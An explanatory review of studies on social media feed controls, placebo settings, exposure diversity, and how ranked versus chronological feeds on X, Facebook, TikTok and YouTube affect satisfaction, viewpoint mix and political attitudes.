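A placebo control gives people a sense of control but does nothing else, like some buttons at pedestrian crossings. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested one on a Twitter feed in *The illusion of control*. Their slider appeared to change how popular the displayed posts were, but actually shuffled them. People with this slider rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people without a setting. When posts did not match the slider's position, participants found ways to explain why the posts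 still fitted.

If that result applied widely, a company could make users happier by adding settings that did nothing, and satisfaction surveys would be poor evidence that a setting worked. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with a larger sample and a design meant to show why a placebo might work.

The researchers analysed answers from 762 American adults recruited from a panel based on a random sample of US households. Each participant chose up to six topics, such as sports or technology, and browsed tweets about them for 60 seconds in a custom-built app. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups.

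| Setting | Order of feed at the start | Participants | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chronological | 66 | – |
| None | Random | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | Chronological | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | Chronological | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | Chronological | 150 | 29% |

Both sliders had seven positions. On the working one, each position showed threads (chains of tweets that reply to each other) from one popularity band, based on likes for the first tweet. The placebo slider shuffled all the threads, divided them into seven equal sets and showed a different set at each position. The feed stayed chronological until a participant turned the filter on or moved the slider.

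Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that they had enjoyed browsing the feed and were satisfied with it. To measure perceived control, the researchers asked whether participants had felt in control and whether the feed had resulted from forces beyond their control.

Satisfaction was similar in all five groups. Converted to a seven-point scale, the estimated gain from a slider was 0.13 points, about an eighth of the 2018 effect. There was a 4% chance that the gain exceeded 0.45 points. This estimate appears to describe the largest gap between any two groups, which was between the working slider and the random feed with no setting. If so, the placebo slider's effect was probably smaller.

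### Four explanations for a placebo effect

The five groups allowed Hsu and colleagues to test four possible reasons why a placebo setting might please people.

| Explanation | How it would work | Who should be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People expect the slider to improve the feed, and then feel that they have improved it | People who use either slider | Slightly more satisfaction, through a greater feeling of control |
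| Clicking | People have learned to associate pressing a button with a reward | People who use any setting, including the swap button | No clear gain |
| Sovereignty | People value being able to take control, even if they never do | Everyone with a setting, including those who do not use it | No clear gain among non-users |
| Randomness | Shuffling brings up more varied or surprising posts | People with a random feed | No clear gain |

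In a one-minute session, perceived control seems to have depended more on using a slider and expecting it to work than on whether it did. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did not produce a stronger feeling of control than the placebo. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied.

Low use explains part of the difference from the 2018 result. If a slider raised average satisfaction by 0.13 points and the whole gain went to the 30% who used one, those people gained about 0.43 points (0.13 ÷ 0.30), which is still less than half of the 2018 effect.

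The case for expectations is weakened by the fact that the researchers randomly assigned the settings, but participants decided whether to use them. Someone who enjoys exploring an app might be more likely both to move the slider and to enjoy the feed. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for familiarity with social media, how much control people felt they had over their lives, and indicators of how good the feed seemed beforehand, but other differences between people who used the settings and people who didn't may remain.

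The swap button provides a partial check, because people who like exploring would probably press it too. The 43 people who pressed it showed a smaller gain in perceived control than slider users, but the group is too small for a precise comparison. The researchers did not measure expectations directly, because asking people what they expect can change their expectations.

### Why the earlier effect was larger

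Hsu and colleagues suspected that the 2018 effect might have been larger because its participants were Twitter users looking at their own feeds, so they analysed 123 people who browsed their own timelines, most of them recruited for two follow-up experiments. Some tried several versions in turn, and some had a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". About 60% to 67% of those with a slider used it, roughly twice the share in the main experiment. But average satisfaction was no higher with the working slider than with no setting.

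Another possibility is that the 2018 slider was useful for seeing new posts, even if it was a placebo for filtering by popularity. Participants saw ten posts at a time and had to move the slider to see others, although these did not match its label. In the later experiment, participants could scroll to see more posts, so they did not need the slider for that.

In the follow-up experiments, people who had a slider but did not use it felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these participants may have understood "control" differently. In the opening example, Ben feels in control because he could change the feed, and Carla because she thinks she has changed it. Perhaps only a feeling like Carla's makes people happier with what they see.

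*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, also casts doubt on the idea that having a choice is enough. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, letting people choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted. The experiments measured beliefs about outcomes, not enjoyment of a feed, so they support the smaller placebo estimate only indirectly.

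One minute is also too short to show how people react to a setting over several weeks. Someone may enjoy moving a slider once but stop trusting it when the same unwanted posts keep appearing. The researchers warn of a "nocebo effect", in which distrust makes even a working setting less satisfying. Many real controls are harder to judge than the slider, which changed the feed immediately. A "see less like this" button alters the feed after an unknown delay and for an unknown length of time.

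### Being held to one feed

Researchers can also study control by removing some of it. Wang and colleagues' browser extension recorded a week of normal use, in which participants could switch freely between X's two timelines, and then restricted them to one timeline at a time. During the week of normal use, 43% saw posts from both timelines. After each week, the researchers asked participants to rate their satisfaction with their experience of the platform on a five-point scale.

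| Week | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Free to switch | 3.38 |
| Chronological timeline only | 3.23 |
| Ranked timeline only | 3.21 |

Scores were significantly lower in both restricted weeks than in the free week, but did not differ significantly between the two restricted weeks. The type of feed made little difference to satisfaction, although participants saw about 700 more posts in the ranked week than in the chronological one.

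Wang and colleagues interpret the fall in satisfaction as disappointment at losing the ability to choose, which would explain why it was about the same size in both restricted weeks. However, the free week always came first, so the passing of time is another possible cause.

If satisfaction fell by 0.11 points a week because participants were tiring of X or of the study, the scores for the three weeks would be 3.38, 3.27 and 3.16. Because the order of the two restricted weeks was random, about half of each feed's ratings would come from the second week and half from the third. Both feeds would average about 3.22, almost exactly what the researchers found, even if nobody minded losing the choice.

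A single news event is a less likely explanation. Participants joined at different times in November and December 2023, so an event that made X less pleasant for everyone would have fallen in the free week for some and in a restricted week for others.

The intervention itself may also have annoyed participants. An extension that changes a familiar page can feel intrusive, even if it removes an option the person never uses. But the extension restricted only the home page on a desktop browser. About two-thirds of the posts people saw in the free week came from elsewhere on X, such as profiles, and participants could still visit those parts of the site.

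Comparing people who had switched between timelines with people who had not would help distinguish these explanations. The ranked week would look normal to someone who had only ever used the ranked timeline. If that person's satisfaction fell as much as a regular switcher's, time or annoyance would be a more likely cause than losing a useful choice. The published averages do not separate the two groups.

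A new experiment could measure the effect of time by leaving one group free to switch for all three weeks. It could also measure the annoyance of a changed page by having the extension make an equally noticeable change for another group without removing any options.

In the placebo experiments, participants who had a slider but did not use it were no more satisfied than those without one, which gives some reason to doubt the loss-of-choice explanation. But people may mind losing a choice they are used to more than they enjoy gaining a new one. The fall in satisfaction is consistent with people valuing the ability to switch, but this experiment cannot show that they do.

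### Describing a feed in words

Most settings let users respond to posts or adjust categories that the company has chosen. Language models let users describe what they want instead, as in Bonsai, a system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky. If a user asks for thoughtful posts from climate policy experts, for example, a language model lists possible sources and writes rules about what to include or leave out. The system then collects posts from accounts, lists, hashtags, searches and existing feeds, and scores and ranks them. Users choose how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

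Bonsai lets users inspect and edit the result at each stage of building a feed. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new posts, filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones, and felt a stronger sense of agency. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it.

Bonsai also raised users' expectations that the feed would match what they had asked for. High expectations may make a feed seem better in a one-minute test, but over several weeks they may make each unsuitable post more disappointing. Participants wanted to see how the system had interpreted their requests before they trusted it. The study had only 15 users and no comparison group, so it shows that such a feed is possible, but not how much it would increase most people's sense of control.

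Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, examined whether people want more controls. They built a system for Bluesky and had ten participants compare three versions of it, each adding controls to the one before. Participants used broad controls to set the feed's general direction, buttons on posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. How much work a version felt like depended less on the number of controls than on whether participants could check what a control had done and correct it if it had gone wrong.

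This fits what the Mastodon users said about chronological order. Users can check that a feed is chronological by looking at the times of the posts. A ranked feed is harder to check, so people may not trust a control over it until they can see what the control changes.

### Meta's topic and plain-language controls

Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons for individual Facebook posts in 2022 (*New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*) and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". A user who presses "Not interested" on a post about a football transfer might be tired of football, that player or the account that posted it, and pressing the button doesn't indicate which.

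Instagram's newer control, Your Algorithm, shows users an AI-generated summary of their inferred interests and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the control launched in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, and expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change in one place applies to all three.

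Facebook introduced plain-language controls for its feed algorithm in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can tell a chatbot what they want to see in the main feed and in Reels. When they press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. The answer could show that the user in the example was tired only of transfer rumours.

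These controls give users more say over the topics in their feeds, but Meta has not said that they change what its ranking software optimises for. Someone who asks for more posts about gardening may still get the gardening posts most likely to provoke a reaction. A request for calmer posts, or for friends' news first, concerns how the feed chooses posts and not only their topics. Bonsai lets users directly set how much popularity counts, whereas Meta's control mainly adjusts a list of interests.

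### Evidence that Meta's controls change the feed

Most of the evidence comes from Meta. Facebook said that recommendations would "update in real time" after a request. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), a later report on Meta's technical account of the system, adds that the software gives newly added topics extra weight for a limited period. This explains how a request could change the feed, but not how large the change is or how much of it lasts.

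Instagram also labels some posts with the topic that led the app to recommend them, such as "From Running". Users can press the label to see more posts on the topic or change their preferences. The labels give users some of the feedback that Pilot's participants valued, but they do not show how much difference a request made. Suppose posts about running already made up 10% of someone's recommendations before she asked for more. If the app then began to label those posts, she would see signs of her request throughout the feed, and the labels would look much the same whether the share stayed at 10% or rose to 20%.

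No independent audit of either control appears to have been published by early December 2026. Researchers could run one with pairs of artificial accounts that behave identically, except that one account in each pair asks for more posts on a topic. The difference between their feeds would show the effect of the request. Researchers could also test requests for fewer posts on a topic, since a system may be better at adding a topic than at removing one.

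Such an audit would need to last for weeks because the extra weight is temporary. It should also include accounts whose behaviour conflicts with their requests, because a control matters most to users in that position. For example, a user might request fewer celebrity videos but keep watching them to the end, so the software must be designed to prioritise either the request or the viewing behaviour.

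## Diversity of sources and viewpoints

Exposure diversity is the variety in the posts a person sees. It has at least three parts: source diversity (who published the posts), topic diversity (what they are about) and viewpoint diversity (which opinions or political sides they represent). If ten left-wing commentators discuss the same court case, they provide ten sources but only one topic and perhaps one viewpoint.

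### Counting sources, topics and viewpoints

The simplest measure of source diversity is the number of accounts in a feed. But this treats an account that supplies one post the same as an account that supplies half the feed. A measure based on entropy takes the shares into account:

effective number of sources = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

pᵢ is source i's share of the posts, and ln is the natural logarithm. If four sources supply 25% each, the effective number is 4. If their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the sum is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6. A feed with these unequal shares is about as varied as one divided equally among 2.6 sources.

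The same formula works for topics and viewpoints, and one of the three results can rise while another falls. Suppose a user switches from feed A to feed B, each with 20 posts.

| Feed | Posts | Effective sources | Effective topics | Effective viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five from each of two left-wing and two right-wing newspapers, all about an election | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Two from each of ten left-wing accounts, half about the election and half about housing | 10 | 2 | 1 |

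Feed B has more sources and topics, but the right-wing view has disappeared. Something similar may have happened on Twitter in 2020. Bandy and Diakopoulos found that ranking greatly increased the number of accounts in their artificial users' timelines. According to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), the same audit found that ranking suppressed bipartisan accounts and amplified niche partisan ones.

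Many audits use the Gini coefficient instead, which is 0 when every source gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when a few sources get nearly all of it. The feed with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has a Gini coefficient of 0.45. It measures equality and ignores the number of sources, so a feed split equally between two accounts and a feed split equally among 200 both score 0. Adding many accounts that appear only once can make a feed more varied by the effective number but less equal by the Gini coefficient.

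### The filter-bubble argument

The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalisation can isolate people among views like their own. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, distinguish filter bubbles, in which the platform's software selects what people see, from echo chambers, which people create for themselves by following like-minded accounts and avoiding others.

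The argument starts from the assumption that people react more often to posts they agree with. Ranking software uses these reactions to place such posts higher. Users then have fewer chances to react to anything else, so the software's estimate of their interests becomes more one-sided, and opposing views gradually disappear from the feed.

Engagement ranking may not narrow the range of views a user sees. People also react to posts that annoy them, which may lead the software to show them more of the other side. Recommended posts can introduce views that none of the user's followed accounts hold. And if someone follows only people who agree with them, a chronological feed would be one-sided too. A one-sided ranked feed is therefore not enough to establish a filter bubble, because researchers also have to know what the user would have seen without the ranking.

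Surveys cannot provide that comparison. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues asked 451 Romanian Facebook users in spring 2025 how far they agreed with statements such as "opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". The largest group they identified, made up of younger people, knew a good deal about algorithms but also reported strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. These answers describe how people perceive their feeds and themselves, and someone who feels surrounded by agreement might see plenty of opposing posts and scroll past them.

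### News links in X's two feeds

Wang and colleagues made the comparison directly in late 2023, in the experiment that gave each participant a week of each X timeline. Their 243 American participants saw 846,494 posts over three weeks, the first of which was normal use. Of these posts, 14,817 linked to news outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores sources from −42 (most liberal) to +42 (most conservative) and rates their reliability from 0 to 64.

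The researchers predicted, in advance, that the ranked timeline would contain less news and that this news would be more like-minded, more extreme and less reliable. The ranked timeline did contain less news, but the other three predictions did not hold.

| Measure | Prediction for ranked timeline | Result compared with chronological timeline |
|---|---|---|
| News links as a share of posts seen | Lower | 0.94%, compared with 3.26% |
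| Like-mindedness of news sources | Higher | Lower by 2.82 points |
| Extremity of news sources | Higher | Lower by 1.22 points |
| Reliability of news sources | Lower | No significant difference |

The evidence is stronger for extremity than for like-mindedness. If the timelines did not really differ, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 0.3% of the time for extremity and about 3% of the time for like-mindedness. The effect on extremity is modest, roughly the difference between the *New York Times*, which Ad Fontes scored at −8.13, and an outlet scored at −6.9.

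The experiment found no clear difference in news reliability, though a small difference in either direction is possible. The results therefore do not support the paper's abstract, which describes the ranked news as "slightly more reliable".

The percentages in the first row cover everything participants saw on X in each week, including posts on profile pages. During the week of normal use, news links made up 7.5% of posts in the average chronological timeline and 1.6% in the average ranked one. Participants saw about 700 more posts in the ranked week than in the chronological week, but about 30 fewer with news links. In another experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues also found that ranking demoted news outlets.

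News links were so rare that the results on like-mindedness and extremity describe only a small part of what participants saw. The results exclude political posts without a link, such as a commentator's opinion or a video of a speech. The score also reflects the outlet, not the article or the person sharing it, so if a liberal user posts a Fox News article to mock it, the link counts as conservative news.

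### Milder news or more varied news?

Wang and colleagues measured like-mindedness with a congruence score:

congruence = user's ideology × source's bias

Users' ideology is scored from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative). If an extremely liberal user sees a link to the *New York Times*, which is rated −8.13, the link scores −3 × −8.13 = 24.39. For a slightly conservative user (+1), the same link scores −8.13. A higher average means that the user's news comes more from like-minded sources.

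This score's weakness is that it combines which side a source is on with how far it is from the centre. For example, a liberal user with an ideology of −2 might see one of three sets of four links.

| Bias of the four sources | Average congruence | Average extremity | Links from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16, −16, −16, −16 | 32 | 16 | 0% |
| −4, −4, −4, −4 | 8 | 4 | 0% |
| −16, −16, +8, +8 | 8 | 12 | 50% |

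Congruence falls from 32 to 8 whether the user switches to milder liberal outlets or starts to see conservative ones, but only the set with conservative outlets contains any cross-cutting news.

The change in extremity helps indicate which of these happened on X. If every link comes from the user's own side, the fall in congruence equals the fall in extremity multiplied by the strength of the user's views. For someone with an ideology of −2 or +2, a fall of 1.22 in extremity would reduce congruence by 2.44, which is most of the 2.82 fall that the researchers found. Milder sources on the same side could therefore explain much of the result, depending on how strong the participants' views were.

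The week of normal use provides another rough check, because the researchers reported how many news links came from the other side.

| Users | Chronological timeline | Ranked timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users: links to right-leaning outlets | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Right-leaning users: links to left-leaning outlets | 13.5% | 11.8% |

The ranked timeline had a slightly larger share of cross-cutting links for left-leaning users and a slightly smaller share for right-leaning users. Participants chose which timeline to open that week, so the ranking may not have caused either difference. But the figures do not suggest a large shift towards the other side's news.

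A timeline can also have a larger share of cross-cutting news links but fewer of them in total. If left-leaning users saw the average number of news links, 10,000 posts in their chronological timelines would include about 11 links to right-leaning outlets (10,000 × 7.5% × 1.5%), compared with about four in their ranked timelines. The cross-cutting share of their news would be 80% higher in the ranked timeline, but they would have to scroll more than twice as far to find each cross-cutting link.

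The score also weights some users more heavily than others in the average. The same link counts three times as much for an extremely liberal user as for a slightly liberal one, and a user exactly in the centre scores 0 whatever they read.

### Posts from the other side on Twitter and Facebook

In the 2023 experiment in which people rated posts from both of their Twitter timelines, they judged each post's political leaning themselves, so the measure does not rely on news links. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 48% of political posts in the chronological timeline came from the reader's own side and 11% from the other, compared with 50% and 16% in the ranked timeline. The rest were moderate.

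The other side supplied 11 ÷ (48 + 11), or about 19%, of partisan (non-moderate) posts in the chronological timeline and 16 ÷ (50 + 16), or about 24%, in the ranked one. Ranking made political posts more partisan but less one-sided, which is why the researchers reported finding no evidence of a filter bubble.

The 2020 Facebook experiment seems to contradict this because its ranked feed added more like-minded than opposing content, but the same calculation leads to a different conclusion.

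| Platform and feed | Own side | Other side | Neither | Other side's share of partisan posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, chronological | 48% | 11% | 41% | 19% |
| Twitter, ranked | 50% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Facebook, chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 28% |
| Facebook, ranked | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 28% |

Facebook's ranking increased like-minded content by 12% and opposing content by 11%, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed. It mainly replaced content from the middle with content from both sides. The feed became narrower if judged by the loss of content from the middle or the increase in like-minded posts, but not if judged by the balance between the sides.

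The two platforms' percentages are not directly comparable. The Twitter figures are shares of political posts, as judged by readers. The Facebook figures are shares of the whole feed, with posts classified by the politics of the friend, Page or group they came from.

A feed can show people more posts from their political opponents without showing them their opponents' best arguments. About 46% of political posts in Twitter's ranked timeline were hostile to one side, and 34% attacked the side the reader opposed, which leaves about 12% that attacked the reader's own side. If all of that 12% came from the 16% of posts that leaned toward the opposing side, three-quarters of the posts readers saw from their opponents attacked the reader's side. Such a feed has more viewpoint diversity by the usual measures, but it may teach people little about what their opponents think.

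### Why a chronological feed can be narrow

People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so a chronological feed mostly shows them views they share. A ranked feed that also recommends posts from accounts they don't follow can show them more opposing views, even if its ranking favours posts from their own side.

Suppose 10% of the partisan posts from the accounts a user follows come from the other side. A ranked feed places those posts lower, so they make up only 6% of the partisan posts it shows from followed accounts. But half of the partisan posts in the ranked feed are recommended ones, and 20% of those come from the other side. The overall share is 13%, the average of 6% and 20%, so the ranked feed is broader than the chronological one, where the share is 10%. If only 10% of the recommended posts came from the other side, the overall share would be 8% and the ranked feed would be narrower.

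There is some evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured like-minded accounts among those that people followed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used data from volunteers to measure how ranking changed the visibility of accounts they followed. For 51 far-left participants, ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). It made posts from right-leaning accounts 11.2% less visible, but the confidence interval for that estimate included zero. Ranking also amplified like-minded accounts for 92 participants on the left and centre-left.

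This finding is compatible with the lower congruence in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because one concerns the order of posts from followed accounts and the other concerns news links from any account. The difference may also help explain why Facebook's ranking did not increase the other side's share in 2020. Its feed at the time drew mainly on friends, Pages and groups, so there were fewer outside posts to offset any preference for like-minded ones.

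### Twitter's study of politicians

The best-known study of political ranking came from Twitter itself. Huszár and colleagues compared the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed with a sample of users on the ranked one. They calculated how much further ranking spread politicians' posts:

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

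A post counted as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second. If a party's posts reached 15% of the ranked group and 10% of the chronological group, their amplification was 50%.

The researchers studied the accounts of 3,634 legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Leaving out senior members of the government did not change the pattern, and neither governing nor opposition parties had a consistent advantage.

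In countries where far-left or far-right parties held many seats, ranking generally amplified these parties less than it amplified moderate ones.

However, when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Party and individual results can differ because politicians from one party may reach many of the same people. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in an equally large ranked group. In the chronological group, both politicians in each party reach the same 10 people. In the ranked group, party A's politicians reach the same 20 people, while party B's each reach a different 20. Amplification is 100% for every politician and for party A, but 300% for party B, whose total reach rises from 10 to 40. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political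 Content on TikTok* (2026) cites this study as an example of how an audit's result can depend on whether it measures groups or individuals.

The results for American news outlets also depended on how the researchers classified the outlets. When they used ratings from the company AllSides, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and outlets on the right marginally more than those on the left. When they used Ad Fontes ratings, the most left-wing outlets had relatively low amplification, at 10.5%. The two companies largely agree about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tends to place outlets on the left closer to the centre. Wang and colleagues used only Ad Fontes ratings, so different ratings might have changed their congruence scores too.

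Amplification is weak evidence about whether any individual's feed became more varied. A party's posts could reach more people because ranking introduced them to its opponents or to supporters who had previously missed them. In their later simulation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that ranking mostly reached supporters, favouring politicians on each user's own side.

### X around the 2024 election

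Two audits of X with artificial accounts covered the 2024 US presidential election, and they appear to disagree about cross-cutting content. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts from early October to mid-November. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and Democratic politicians, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and Republican politicians, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. No account liked or clicked on anything.

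The researchers examined only recommended posts, which made up 56% to 62% of the timelines of accounts that followed anyone. They compared the recommendations on partisan accounts with those on balanced accounts. Left-leaning accounts received more posts from left-wing commentators and fewer from Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The reverse was true of right-leaning accounts. Following 14 partisan accounts was enough to produce this difference.

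Morosini and colleagues compared X's ranked feed with its chronological one, using accounts controlled by a language model. Right-leaning posts were more common in the ranked feed overall, but the results differed between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

| Type of post | Change with ranking, left-leaning accounts | Change with ranking, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22% | +25% |
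| Left-leaning | No clear change | −17% |
| Toxic | +80% | No clear change |

X's ranking made political content more mixed for left-leaning accounts, which saw more from the right, and more one-sided for right-leaning accounts, which saw less from the left and more from their own side. The left-leaning accounts also saw far more toxic posts, but the published averages do not show whether the toxic posts were the ones from the right.

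The two audits can both be right because they use different baselines. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 5% of a left-leaning user's chronological feed, 8% of that user's ranked feed and 20% of a balanced user's ranked feed. Ranking raises the left-leaning user's share of right-leaning posts by 60%, but that share is still 60% lower than the balanced user's. The chronological baseline is the better test of whether ranking narrows a person's feed, while the balanced baseline shows how much ranked feeds on X differ between people who follow different accounts.

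Ye and colleagues suggest that X may have moved away from promoting moderate content since earlier studies such as the one by Wang and colleagues. The different results could also be due to the change of baseline and the switch from news links to recommended accounts.

Their accounts that followed nobody provide evidence that X's default feed leans right. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended most to them, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Recommendations were unevenly distributed in all four groups, with an average Gini coefficient above 0.45, and were most concentrated for right-leaning accounts. A new user could therefore see many unfamiliar accounts while a few of them took up much of the feed.

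### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok's For You feed does not depend on follows, so it has no obvious chronological version to use as a baseline. Researchers usually compare accounts with different interests instead or track how one account's feed changes.

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) analysed 323 week-long tests in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days. Both kinds of account mostly received videos from their own side. But Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

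Videos attacking the other party drove most of this imbalance. The researchers found that differences in likes, views, comments, shares and followers could not explain it. They estimated that, to explain the imbalance, a hidden measure of popularity would have to differ between the parties 98 times as much as likes did. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, which were 23% of the total, but a check suggested that the others had a similar political mix.

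A more recent audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a lean in the other direction. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Accounts that watched only left-leaning or only right-leaning political videos continued to receive mostly that side, with no drift towards either. But four accounts that watched and liked videos from both sides received mainly left-leaning ones. Their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). This is equivalent to the right-leaning share falling from 15% to 10%, and the effective number of viewpoints from about 1.5 to 1.4.

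The researchers caution that political events in the United States may have affected which videos were popular at the time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, a 2025 paper on repeating earlier studies, reports that such findings are hard to reproduce and valid only in the short term. Changes in the news, TikTok's software or the audit's design could each explain why one audit found a Republican lean and the next did not.

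Pecher and colleagues also tested how the topics shown to accounts changed over time. They gave 32 accounts an initial interest in one of four divisive subjects, eight accounts per subject, and had them watch and like any cooking videos that appeared later. Over 15 days, the accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos. Those interested in the flat-earth conspiracy theory received 735 videos about it, those interested in vaccines 126, and those interested in climate change only six. For the three subjects other than politics, cooking videos gradually replaced videos on the original subject.

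Popularity alone probably does not explain this, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. TikTok may treat subjects prone to misinformation differently. A feed full of recipes has little topic diversity, but it does not surround users with people who share their view of vaccines, though it also gives them little chance to encounter a different view.

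Evidence about YouTube is similarly mixed. Ye and colleagues contrast a 2023 audit by Haroon and colleagues, in which partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their politics, with a 2024 audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which recommendations tended to move partisan users towards the centre.

Figeac (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, audited YouTube's News section during the 2022 French presidential campaign using automated accounts with no viewing history. This design isolates what YouTube's software selects before it has any data about a viewer. It can reveal a political lean that affects every new user, like the one Ye and colleagues found on X, but not a filter bubble, which forms only after the software has adapted to what a particular person watches.

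## Political attitudes and the accounts people follow

A feed can influence people's politics through the posts it shows them and through the accounts it leads them to follow, which may affect what they see long after they change feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in a field experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid users in the United States to spend seven weeks on either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, then asked about their political views.

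### Two experiments in one

The polling firm YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some had to switch and others kept the feed they had.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning ranking on. Among people who started on the ranked feed, the same comparison shows the effect of turning ranking off. Both comparisons are experimental because people were randomly assigned to switch or stay. Earlier research, including Meta's 2020 study, had tested only the effect of turning ranking off.

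The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for that survey, and 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Some ran a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of those were on the assigned feed. About 22% of participants dropped out, at almost the same rate in both feed groups.

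The researchers worked without X's help. Participants knew which feed they had, but not what the researchers expected to find.

### Turning ranking on changed some opinions

The table shows all four groups' answers after seven weeks. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine, and the investigations are the criminal cases against Donald Trump. The priorities row shows how closely people's main policy concerns matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

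| Outcome | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Ranking turned on (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Ranking turned off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

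The researchers also combined related questions into indexes and adjusted for participants' initial characteristics. The figures are intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, and positive figures for attitudes mean a conservative or pro-Kremlin shift.

| Index | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Trump investigations | +0.08 | 0.00 |
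| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every index except the last, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. An effect of 0.12 SD is small for an individual. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person whose ranking was turned on was more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

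Turning ranking on and turning it off probably had effects of different sizes on attitudes, although a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other do not prove this. The group that started on the ranked feed was about three times as large, so its estimate is more precise. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD for the effect of turning ranking off. If turning it off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the estimate should have been close to −0.12. The evidence of a similar difference for engagement is weaker, because chance could explain the gap between a rise of 0.14 and a fall of 0.06.

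The change in attitudes came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

The University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the research that opinions about current events may change faster than party loyalties, which would explain why people changed their views on Ukraine but not their party. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports that affective polarization changed within days when researchers moved hostile posts up or down in people's feeds.

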